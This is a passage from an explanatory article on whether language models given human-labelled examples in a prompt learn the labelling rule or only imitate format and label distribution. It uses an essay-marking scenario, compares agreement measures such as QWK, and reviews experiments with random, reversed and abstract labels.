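# Human-labelled examples in prompts: whether language models learn the task or imitate the style

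## What examples in a prompt can convey

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt. One common way to get a particular kind of answer is to put worked examples in the prompt. For instance, a user can supply several film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a new review with no label. The model will most likely continue with one of those two words. People now use the same method for judgements that are hard to write down as instructions, such as grading essays or reviewing manuscripts. They hope that a handful of cases marked by a human will teach the model that person's judgement. The model may instead reproduce only the outward form of the judgement, or apply standards for good work that it already had.

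Here, an example is an input paired with a human answer, called its label, which can be a word, a score or a whole written comment. A prompt contains k examples, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), where each x is an input and each y its label, followed by a new input x whose label y the model predicts. If there are only a few possible labels, the model computes the probability of each one, P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x), and the most probable label is chosen. If the label is a comment, the model predicts it piece by piece in the same way.

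Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave few-shot prompting its name and standard form in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. A few-shot prompt includes a handful of examples, while a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. Fine-tuning, the older alternative, changes the weights and usually needs thousands of labelled cases. A few-shot prompt leaves the weights alone, and any change in behaviour that the examples cause is called in-context learning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) points out that, as a result, nothing carries over from one call to the next. A teacher who wants the model to mark thirty essays in separate calls has to send the examples thirty times.

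"Learning" from examples in a prompt can refer to different abilities. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) first describes a model that adds a file to a software project and matches the style and content of the existing files, then a model that infers a task from a few examples and applies it to new cases. When the task is marking, these two abilities can produce the same output.

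### The harsh marker

Suppose a teacher who marks essays from 1 to 6 pastes five essays into a prompt, each with a score and a short comment such as "Thin. No evidence." or "Rambles. What is the point?" Three essays have a 2, one has a 1 and one has a 3. The prompt ends with a sixth, unmarked essay. The model gives it a 2 and the comment "Weak. Claims without support." The prompt contains no written marking standard, so anything the model has picked up about this teacher came from the five marked essays.

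The teacher may well conclude that the model now marks as the teacher does. But the five examples contained several things, and any of them could have contributed to that 2:

- The output format: a number, then a comment of a few words.
- The set of labels: whole numbers, no halves and no letter grades. The examples do not even show that the scale goes up to 6.
- The spread of scores: nothing above 3, and mostly 2s, which makes 2 a safe guess for any essay at all.
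- The type of text: school essays on a set question, as opposed to newspaper columns or short stories.
- Tone and sentiment. The comments are curt in tone and unfavourable in sentiment, and these can come apart ("Clear. Well argued." is curt praise). A low number is also what normally goes with an unfavourable comment, so the sentiment alone might pull the score down.
- The marking standard, meaning the rule by which this teacher gets from an essay to a score. Say that unsupported claims cost a great deal and bad spelling costs almost nothing.

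*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) divides the content of examples in much the same way. It separates the pairing of each input with its correct label from the kind of text the inputs come from, the set of possible labels, and the format. The division matters because random labels often did little harm in the paper's experiments. In the teacher's examples, only the pairing conveys the standard. If the teacher had handed over the essays in one pile and the scores and comments in another, without showing which belonged together, a reader could still have worked out everything else on the list.

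### Imitation, recognition and learning

There are three possible explanations for the model's 2, which differ in what the model did with the examples. They are easiest to tell apart using a new essay for which they imply different scores. This essay has a lot of good evidence and many spelling mistakes, and this teacher would give it a 5.

Surface imitation means reproducing the examples' format, vocabulary, tone, sentiment or spread of labels without using the rule that links inputs to labels. A model that only does this gives the badly spelled essay a 2 with a curt, unfavourable comment, but it would also give an excellent essay a 2.

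In task recognition, the examples identify a task that the model already learned in training, and the model applies what it knew. The five essays show that the task is to mark school writing. The model then marks the new essay by the standard of good writing it already has, which probably includes spelling, and gives it perhaps a 3.

In task learning, the model infers a rule from the examples and applies it to new inputs. Here it infers that this teacher scores on evidence, not spelling, and gives a 5. That is hard to do from this prompt because no example shows what a 5 looks like.

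Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, put the difference between recognition and learning into an equation. When a model only recognises the task,

P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

The left side of the equation gives the model each essay paired with its score, while the right side gives it the essays and scores separately. The two sides are equal if the pairing doesn't affect the prediction, so the teacher could shuffle the five scores among the five essays and get the same answer for the sixth. If the model were learning the task, shuffling would matter because it destroys the rule connecting essays to scores.

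But surface imitation also satisfies the equation. A model that always answers 2 gives the same answer regardless of which essay had which score. With recognition, unlike imitation, the prediction changes with the quality of the new essay, so telling them apart requires varying the new essay, or the tone of the comments, as well as the labels.

Task recognition doesn't fit the usual choice between "understanding" the examples and "merely imitating" them. A model that recognises the task may be a competent marker that separates strong essays from weak ones and can give sensible reasons. But this competence did not come from the examples, and a different teacher's marks on the same five essays would have led to the same scores. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) was early to argue that few-shot prompts mostly work this way. If their main function is to locate a task the model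 already knows, a well-written instruction with no examples might do as well. This matters little if a teacher only wants competent marking, but it is a serious problem if the marks must follow a particular school's standard, because the scores can look sensible without following it.

The boundary between recognising a task and learning one is not sharp. In 2020, Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training, through adapting to a particular style of a familiar task, to learning a skill entirely from scratch. They thought that unscrambling words or using made-up ones was probably close to learning from scratch, while translation had to come from training. They added that it is not clear which skills humans learn from scratch either. Pan and colleagues concede that what looks like learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps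 the pattern in the examples back onto a concept from training. For example, teachers who forgive bad spelling exist and people have written about them, so a model that marks like one may be selecting a type of marker it already knows. For practical purposes this still counts as task learning if the selection depends on which essay got which score. The distinction is still useful, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses it to classify models' internal components.

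A model may predict labels correctly without being able to state the rule behind them. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) separates the two abilities by assuming that a hidden concept c produced every label, so that yᵢ = c(xᵢ). The model can use the examples to predict the label of a new input or to state c. In the teacher's case, it would either score the sixth essay or write a sentence such as "evidence counts heavily and spelling hardly at all". Both abilities matter to someone who hopes to pass on evaluative skill, which is the ability to tell better work from worse by a given standard and for reasons that belong to that standard.

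### Scale and discrimination

Most studies of marking measure how closely a model's scores match a human's, and the choice of measure greatly affects what they can show about what the examples did. Four measures are common.

Exact agreement is the share of essays to which model and human give the same score. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two scores. Rank correlation compares only the order of the essays. Spearman's version replaces each marker's scores with ranks and correlates the ranks, which gives 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. Kendall's τ compares the essays two at a time. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, squaring the gaps so that a three-point gap weighs nine times as much as a one-point gap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement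 Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found that QWK was the most common measure.

Exact agreement, mean absolute error and rank correlation can give very different results for the same scores. If a teacher scores five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the model's exact agreement is 0 because none of its scores match the teacher's. Its mean absolute error is 1 because every score is one point too high. Its rank correlation is 1, the best possible, because it puts the essays in the same order as the teacher.

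For QWK, the formula in *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark of data-science tasks that includes essay scoring, comes down to

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

The observed gap is always one point, so the top of the fraction is 1. The bottom is the average squared gap when each of the teacher's five scores is paired with each of the model's five, as if the model's scores had been assigned at random. Those 25 squared gaps add up to 125, so their average is 5. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The model got no score right, but 0.8 counts as "almost perfect" agreement by the convention that *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows.

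The teacher's scores might instead bunch in the middle, as scores often do, at 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The model again scores every essay one point too high and keeps the order right. Although its marking hasn't changed, the chance figure falls to 1.8 and QWK to 0.44, which is moderate by the same convention. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, describe this dependence on the spread of the human scores as a general fault of the kappa family. It makes QWK values from different sets of essays hard to compare.

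The table stays with the bunched class and adds some other markers.

| Marker | Scores given | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point too high | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| The same, less one point | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 3 for every essay | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.4 | undefined | 0 |
| Order reversed | 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 60% | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |

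A marker who gives everyone a 3 does better on exact agreement and mean absolute error than one who ranks the class perfectly but marks everyone a point too high. A marker who ranks the class in reverse order also does better than the generous one on these measures. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, use a reversed marker of this kind to show that scores can have the same average and spread as the human ones and still rank the work backwards.

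Human-labelled examples in a prompt can convey two things about marking, scale and discrimination. Scale is where on the range the scores sit and how far they spread. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses the term "severity" for how harshly a marker maps quality onto the scale, which is one part of this. Discrimination is how well a marker separates items that deserve different scores. The two are separate, so a harsh teacher and a lenient one can agree completely about which essays are better.

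Examples in a prompt can easily correct the scale a model uses. If a model scores essays a point too high, five examples with low scores bring its scores down a point. Between the first and second rows of the table, this shift raises exact agreement from 0 to 100% and QWK from 0.44 to 1, but leaves the rank correlation unchanged. Taking a point off every score doesn't change the order of the essays, so a model that ranked them badly would still do so. A rise in agreement after someone adds examples is thus weak evidence that the model has learned to judge, since simple arithmetic can produce much of the same rise. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) recommends estimating a model's bias, its average signed error, from a small set of human-marked essays and then correcting the scores for it.

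Scale still matters. Yannakoudakis and Cummins prefer measures of agreement to correlations because an exam board has to decide who passes, and a model that consistently marks a point too high or too low will pass or fail the wrong students, however well it ranks them. Yeadon and colleagues give more weight to order, because a marker can match the scale without telling good work from bad. Both are right for their own purposes, but order is the better test of whether examples conveyed a standard, and it should be compared with the same model's ordering under a zero-shot prompt.

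Rank correlation has weaknesses too. It is unreliable when many scores are tied, which is normal on a six-point scale. It also depends on a human ranking that may be inconsistent. A teacher who marked the same essays twice would not rank them the same way both times, and a model cannot be expected to match the teacher's ranking more closely than those two rankings match each other. Finally, a program can rank essays well for the wrong reason. If the better essays in a class also happen to be the longer ones, a program that counts words will rank them well.

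## Experiments that change the labels

In the harsh teacher's prompt, only the pairing of essays with scores shows the marking standard. Researchers can test directly whether a model uses this pairing by attaching the wrong labels to the inputs while keeping the inputs, the possible labels and the layout the same. If the model was relying on the rule that links inputs to labels, its answers should get worse.

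Researchers have altered labels in several ways. Random labels are assigned by chance, so any film review may be labelled "positive" or "negative". Reversed labels swap the two words, so every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". Abstract labels consistently replace the words with unrelated ones, so favourable reviews might all be labelled "foo" and unfavourable ones "bar".

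The table shows the rough accuracy expected of a model that uses its examples in only one way. It assumes two equally common labels and a task the model knows well from training. An answer counts as right if it matches the true label or, with abstract labels, the symbol that stands for it.

| Labels in the examples | Surface imitation | Task recognition | Task learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | high | high |
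| Random | 50% | high | falls towards 50% |
| Reversed | 50% | high | falls towards 0% |
| Abstract | 50% | 50% | high |

A model that relies on recognising the task fails with abstract labels because its training text doesn't link "foo" to favourable or unfavourable reviews. A model that learns from reversed labels scores below 50% accuracy because it applies the reversed rule to each new review.

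Random labels are a weaker test than they seem. In a two-label task, about half of them are correct by chance and the other half contradict those, so the examples contain no rule to learn. A model that can learn from examples may then rely on what it learned in training, and its accuracy will stay high. Reversed labels avoid this problem because they follow a consistent rule.

### Random labels

The argument started in 2022, when Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used 26 datasets in which the answer is chosen from a list, including sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase and question answering, and put 16 examples in each prompt. To determine the model's choice, they used either the direct method, which compares the probability of each label given the input, or the channel method, which compares the probability of the input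 given each label. They counted each combination of model and method as a separate model, so the paper reports 12 models.

Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on tasks with fixed categories and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions. Making every label wrong often reduced performance only slightly more. With all labels wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions. Its performance dropped by nearly 10% on fixed categories, but it still did better with wrongly labelled examples than with none.

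If the pairing contributed so little, something else in the examples had to be helping. Min and colleagues removed the other ingredients one at a time:

- To test the input text, they replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection. This cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- To test the label set, they replaced the labels with random English words. This cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but only 0 to 2 with the channel method, in which the model never has to produce a label.
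- To test the format, they gave the model a list of inputs without labels, or labels without inputs. Either list was about as good as no examples at all, or worse.

One of the six models, MetaICL, had extra training on prompts made of examples. With the direct method, it kept 95% of the benefit on fixed-category tasks when the prompt paired random sentences with labels drawn at random from the right set. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the possible labels in the usual layout, since neither the sentences nor the pairing could have taught it anything about the task. Random labels also lowered MetaICL's scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, the smallest drop of any model. Min and colleagues suggest that this kind of training encourages a model to use the simplest features of the examples and ignore the pairing.

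They concluded that these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. The models already had that link from training. They inferred that examples may fail on any task where the model doesn't already have the link. An unusual marking standard would be such a task.

The paper acknowledges that its averages hide differences between datasets and that its experiments covered only tasks with a short list of answers. On a set of sentences from financial news, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points. It is hard to randomise a written comment, because a wrong comment would still have to be typical of the comments people write.

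### Tasks and measures on which labels matter more

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages had hidden too much. They used 17 classification datasets and mainly GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights. For each dataset they varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy, y:

y = β₀ + β₁s.

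They call the slope β₁ sensitivity. It averaged 0.309 with their set-up, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. Going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower it by about 31 points. The slope varied a great deal between datasets. A few had slightly negative slopes, and one set of hate-speech posts had a slope of 0.815. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct and with entirely wrong labels differed by as much as 80 points.

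Part of the disagreement came from experimental choices that look minor. Yoo and colleagues measured accuracy and favoured the direct method. In comparing their result with the earlier one, they contrasted these choices with the channel method, a score that gives rare labels more weight, and the use of five datasets. The channel method lowered sensitivity to wrong labels, and so did a longer description of the task in the prompt. Sensitivity was also low on tasks the models could barely do. This matters when interpreting any null result, because wrong labels can do little harm if a model is already close to guessing with correct ones.

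The 80-point gap also needs careful interpretation because the hate-speech dataset is unbalanced. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of posts are harmless. With correct labels, most examples in the prompt are labelled "not hate", and a model that always copies the most common label scores 90%. If the labels are reversed, most examples are labelled "hate", and the same copying scores 10%. Accuracy drops by 80 points even though the model never uses the text of a post. Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. Sensitivity fell but remained substantial, at 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. So the distribution of labels explains some of the effect, but the pairing of inputs with labels still matters.

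They also proposed a ratio for how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples).

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 70% with randomly labelled examples and 80% with correctly labelled ones, correct labelling accounts for 10 of the 30 points gained, or one third. The other two thirds come from something else. A teacher could calculate the same ratio using a measure of essay ranking instead of accuracy.

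Accuracy can miss an effect. If the probability a model gives to the right label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its answer and accuracy stay the same. The log likelihood, which is the logarithm of that probability, falls from −0.11 to −0.51. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured log likelihood for the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Falcon families of open models on nine tasks. They tried every number of examples from none up to the most that fitted in the prompt.

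Random labels almost always made predictions worse on tasks that the model could do at all. For the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, the log likelihood fell on all nine tasks, by 0.04 on one paraphrase dataset and by 0.80 on sorting news by topic. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, it fell by 0.51, which is equivalent to the right label's probability falling by 40% on every sentence.

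Kossen and colleagues offer several reasons why the 2022 experiments found so little effect from random labels. Those experiments did not examine probabilities, and they fixed the number of examples at 16, although the damage random labels cause grows as examples are added. Only one of the models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models reacted more strongly to random labels. Some of the tasks may also have been too hard for the models. If these explanations are right, the 2022 result applies to smaller models given few examples, not to in-context learning in general.

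Kossen and colleagues also tried a task that the models could not have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors, labelled each with its writer, and had the models attribute new messages. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the LLaMA 2 models improved with size and with more examples. A model may well have learned in training how people's writing differs in general, but it could learn which habits belonged to which author only from the pairing of messages and labels in the prompt. Of the tasks in these experiments, this is perhaps the closest to learning one teacher's standard, though telling two writers apart is much simpler than judging essays.

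### Reversed and abstract labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels, from none to all. They tested five families of models from OpenAI and Google on two-label tasks, with 16 examples of each label in the prompt. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its answers, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, so the examples cancelled what those models knew about the labels but did not replace it. The smallest models' accuracy hardly changed.

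Model size also mattered when Wei and colleagues replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with the abstract labels "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, and well above chance with 540 billion.

Another experiment used lists of 16 numbers instead of text. Each list's label depended on which side of a hidden threshold it fell. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones did so by at most 9. The model had no familiar category such as sentiment to recognise, so it must have learned some of the rule from the examples.

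The results for instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, are less encouraging for anyone who wants a model to adopt an unusual standard. Google's Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM with abstract labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But with all labels reversed, Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. The extra training improved the models' use of the pairing between inputs and labels, but it increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meaning even more. This may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002, also from an instruction-tuned family, reversed most of its answers.

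Pan and colleagues used these manipulations to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They treated accuracy with random labels as a measure of recognition, since the pairing of inputs and labels is useless there, and accuracy with abstract labels as a measure of learning. To try to prevent models from recognising the task in the abstract-label condition, they left the task description out of the prompts. They also reassigned the symbols at random for each new test item, because even "0" was somewhat associated with "negative".

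They ran both conditions, along with correct labels, on 16 datasets and on models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families (OPT is a set of open models from Meta). With random labels, accuracy stayed about level as models grew and as examples were added. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points on average with 8 examples. With abstract labels, accuracy started lower and rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the ordinary ones. Accuracy with abstract labels rose less steeply for deciding whether one sentence follows from another than for sentiment, which suggests that a model relies more on what it learned in training when the judgement is harder. Essay marking is presumably one of the harder judgements.

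The pattern Pan and colleagues found explains much of the earlier disagreement. Small models given few examples mostly recognise the task, so random labels hurt their performance little. Larger models given more examples also use the pairing of inputs with labels, so wrong labels can hurt their performance more.

Kossen and colleagues also reversed the labels, this time counting an answer as right if it followed the reversed rule. Large models reached accuracies clearly above guessing, but their predictions stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap levelled off instead of closing as examples filled the prompt. Telling the models about the reversal in an instruction helped at first, but the advantage disappeared with more examples. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot remove the effect of preferences from training. Most of the evidence for this concerns certainty.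 A model can give the reversed answer most of the time and still put more probability on the old one than the examples justify.

They also found that the position of an example matters. In one version of the test, the labels in the prompt switched from ordinary to reversed halfway through, and in another they switched from reversed to ordinary. After equal numbers of both, the predictions leaned towards whichever rule came last. If a teacher's prompt includes five marked essays, with the early ones marked leniently and the later ones strictly, the later ones will probably count for more.

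### Small models from 2024 and 2025

The models in these studies are now several generations old. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the reversed-label test with up to eight examples per prompt on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The table gives accuracy against the true labels for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four of the eight datasets, with the average for all eight in the last row.

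| Dataset | No examples | Eight correct | Eight reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all eight | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the label meanings that models of this size have learned. The paper's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both when the labels are different, so the rate would be zero for any model.

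The accuracies support a more moderate conclusion. On SST-2 the model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, so the labels plainly affected it, and it ended about halfway between following the ordinary rule and following the reversed one. The effect also grew with the number of examples. One reversed example lowered accuracy on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for a task of this type, in prompts that had a bare input-and-output layout. Krishna Kumar's prompts began with an instruction to classify sentiment as positive or negative, so the reversed examples contradicted the instruction as well as the model's training. Eight reversed examples were not enough to override both, and the results don't show whether 32 would be.

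In the QQP row, examples with reversed labels raised accuracy by 31 points over no examples. They must have helped with something other than learning the reversed rule, such as identifying the task or settling how to answer, because following that rule would have lowered the score. This fits what Min and colleagues had found three years earlier.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a more favourable result for small models. It compares transformers, the usual design for language models, with state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text, and with hybrids of the two. The labels were swapped, such as "hate" and "non-hate" on a hate-speech task, and an answer counted as right if it followed the reversed rule. All the models improved when given examples, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, and transformers improved most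 as examples were added. Improvement is weaker evidence of learning the reversed rule than accuracy above one half, because a model that sticks to the ordinary meanings starts with nearly every answer marked wrong and can improve a lot without adopting the new rule.

Prompts can now hold far more than 32 examples, which might be enough to override the usual meaning of the labels. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied such prompts. Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models have trouble overriding the meaning of labels even with hundreds of examples. That doesn't settle the question for large models, which followed reversed labels much more readily in the 2023 experiments.

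### Dividing up the gain

Most of these studies compare one kind of label with another. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead divided the total improvement from correct examples over a zero-shot prompt into parts. They tested four instruction-tuned models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral on nine classification datasets, with five examples per prompt.

Their method depends on a practical detail of scoring. A chat model with no examples might answer "neutral" when the only permitted labels are "positive" and "negative". That answer falls outside the label set. Or it might have the right idea in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise, such as "none-entailment" for "non-entailment". The program counts both as wrong. Long and colleagues therefore sorted every answer into one of three groups: outside the label set, inside the set but in an unrecognised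 form, and acceptable. Then they compared each answer before and after adding examples. With N test items in total:

- **Label set** = (answers from outside the set that became acceptable and right − right answers that moved outside the set) / N.
- **Format** = (answers in an unrecognised form that became acceptable and right − right answers that moved into an unrecognised form) / N.
- **Discrimination** = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / N, counting only answers that were acceptable both times.

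Long and colleagues use "format" to mean the wording of the answer, a narrower sense than that of Min and colleagues, who used it for the layout of inputs and labels in the prompt.

RTE is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a test set of 277 sentence pairs, ChatGPT scored 46.57% with no examples, which is worse than random guessing, and 77.18% with five. The gain of 30.61 points makes it look as if the model learned to reason about sentences.

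| Part of the gain | Percentage points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label set | 13.29 | 43% |
| Format | 9.68 | 32% |
| Discrimination | 6.86 | 22% |
| Left over | 0.78 | 3% |
| Total | 30.61 | 100% |

Three quarters of the gain came from getting the model to answer with the right words. The model gave acceptable answers 69% of the time with no examples and 99% of the time with five. Discrimination improved by 6.86 points, or about 19 of the 277 pairs.

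The labels may have had no effect even on those 19 pairs. When Long and colleagues made all the labels in the examples wrong, discrimination on this task still improved by 6.50 points. They also tried a zero-shot prompt that listed the two permitted labels, and ChatGPT scored 80.99%, better than with the examples. Adding examples to that prompt lowered the score to 76.41%.

By definition, the parts should add up to the whole gain, and on RTE they nearly do. On some other datasets, the published figures leave much of the gain unaccounted for. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, ChatGPT gained 36.32 points, but the parts add up to 18.63. The exact shares are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which recurs across models. Examples raised average accuracy by roughly 9 to 19 points, but the average contribution of discrimination ranged from −1.8 points for Mistral to 0.9 for ChatGPT.

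The average gain in discrimination was small because, in each dataset, the examples corrected some wrong answers but made a comparable number of right answers wrong. On one hate-speech dataset, ChatGPT lost 16.58 points of discrimination even though every example was correctly labelled.

Wrong labels can seem harmless because they still show the model which words to use. Across the nine datasets, ChatGPT gained 19.25 points from correctly labelled examples and 18.07 from wrongly labelled ones, and most of the gain came from learning those words. Once the instruction listed the labels, the examples added almost nothing for the two OpenAI models. Someone using a model that already keeps to a stated scale therefore has little to gain from examples in this way.

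Discrimination did improve when Long and colleagues chose examples that resembled the new input. Similar inputs tend to have the same label, so the model may simply have been copying it. To test this, they supplied similar examples taken only from the wrong categories. ChatGPT had gained an average of 21.95 points with similar examples, but it lost 17.47 with these. It lost only 8.39 when the wrong-category examples were picked at random, so the resemblance itself drew the model towards the wrong label. A model that copies the label of a similar example is still using the pairing of inputs with labels. In marking, an essay could get a low score because it shares a topic with a weak essay in the prompt.

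Written answers have no list of labels to change, so in a test on summarising chat conversations, researchers rewrote the example summaries in a more formal style and kept their meaning. ChatGPT's score for overlap with the human summaries fell from 28.81 to 26.74, and GPT-3's fell from 32.29 to 27.57. Nobody had told the models to write formally, but this drop would be expected if they had copied the style of the examples.

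### What changed labels can show

If a model's answers stay the same when the labels change, it probably did not learn the task from that prompt. It might still learn from a prompt with more examples or a rule that is easier to find. Unchanged answers also don't show whether the model imitated the surface style of the examples or recognised a task it already knew.

In a balanced two-label task, accuracy can show whether a model is responding to the content of the new inputs. With random labels in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model Pan and colleagues tested still scored about 10 points above chance, so it must have been using that content. This check is much weaker for essay scores that cluster in the middle of the scale, because giving every essay a 3 already produces a good deal of agreement with the human scores.

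If the answers do change, the reason depends on how the labels changed. Random labels can make a model less accurate through imitation alone, because, as Kossen and colleagues point out, a capable model might recognise that the answers in the prompt are random and give random answers to match. Changing the proportion of each label can have a similar effect, as in the hate-speech data. Reversed labels in equal numbers are better evidence of learning. Neither guessing nor copying the most common label would lower accuracy to 22.5%, so text-davinci-002 must have used some rule from the examples.

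But the rule may have been very simple. A model that already recognises favourable reviews only has to work out that the two words have been swapped. With "foo" and "bar", it only has to work out which symbol goes with which kind of review. Either way, the model uses the examples to answer a single yes-or-no question and relies on its training to judge the reviews. The private messages and the lists of numbers required more, because the models had no existing category to attach the labels to.

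Learning a teacher's standard also requires more than following a change in the scale. Suppose the teacher reverses the scale, so that 1 is the best score and 6 the worst, and the model follows. It could give a 1 to every essay it considers excellent and still give worse scores for spelling mistakes, which this teacher ignores.

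## Experiments that keep the labels correct and change the text

The converse test changes the text of the examples but keeps their labels correct. Researchers reword the inputs or add some incidental feature to them, label each changed input correctly, and leave the test questions unchanged. The rule that links inputs to labels therefore stays the same. A model that learns only this rule from the examples, or uses them only to recognise the task, should answer the test questions as before. If the answers change, something else in the text has affected them.

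In the harsh teacher example, such a test could replace the five essays with five others that are written as letters but deserve the same scores. The teacher's standard hasn't changed, so the sixth essay should still get the same score.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used prompts containing 32 sentences from SST-2, a film-review dataset, each correctly labelled for sentiment. They replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the sentences with edited versions that had the opposite sentiment, and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" was labelled "positive", and the same sentence with "can't" instead of "can" was labelled "negative". Every example and test sentence came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis, so the model did not have to infer the task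 from the examples. They ran each condition 100 times, choosing at random which examples to replace.

The table shows average accuracy on unedited test sentences. The last column is a control in which neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced the text of all 32 examples.

| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Half edited | Three quarters edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
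|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.0% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
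| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Three larger Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights, stayed above 98% throughout.

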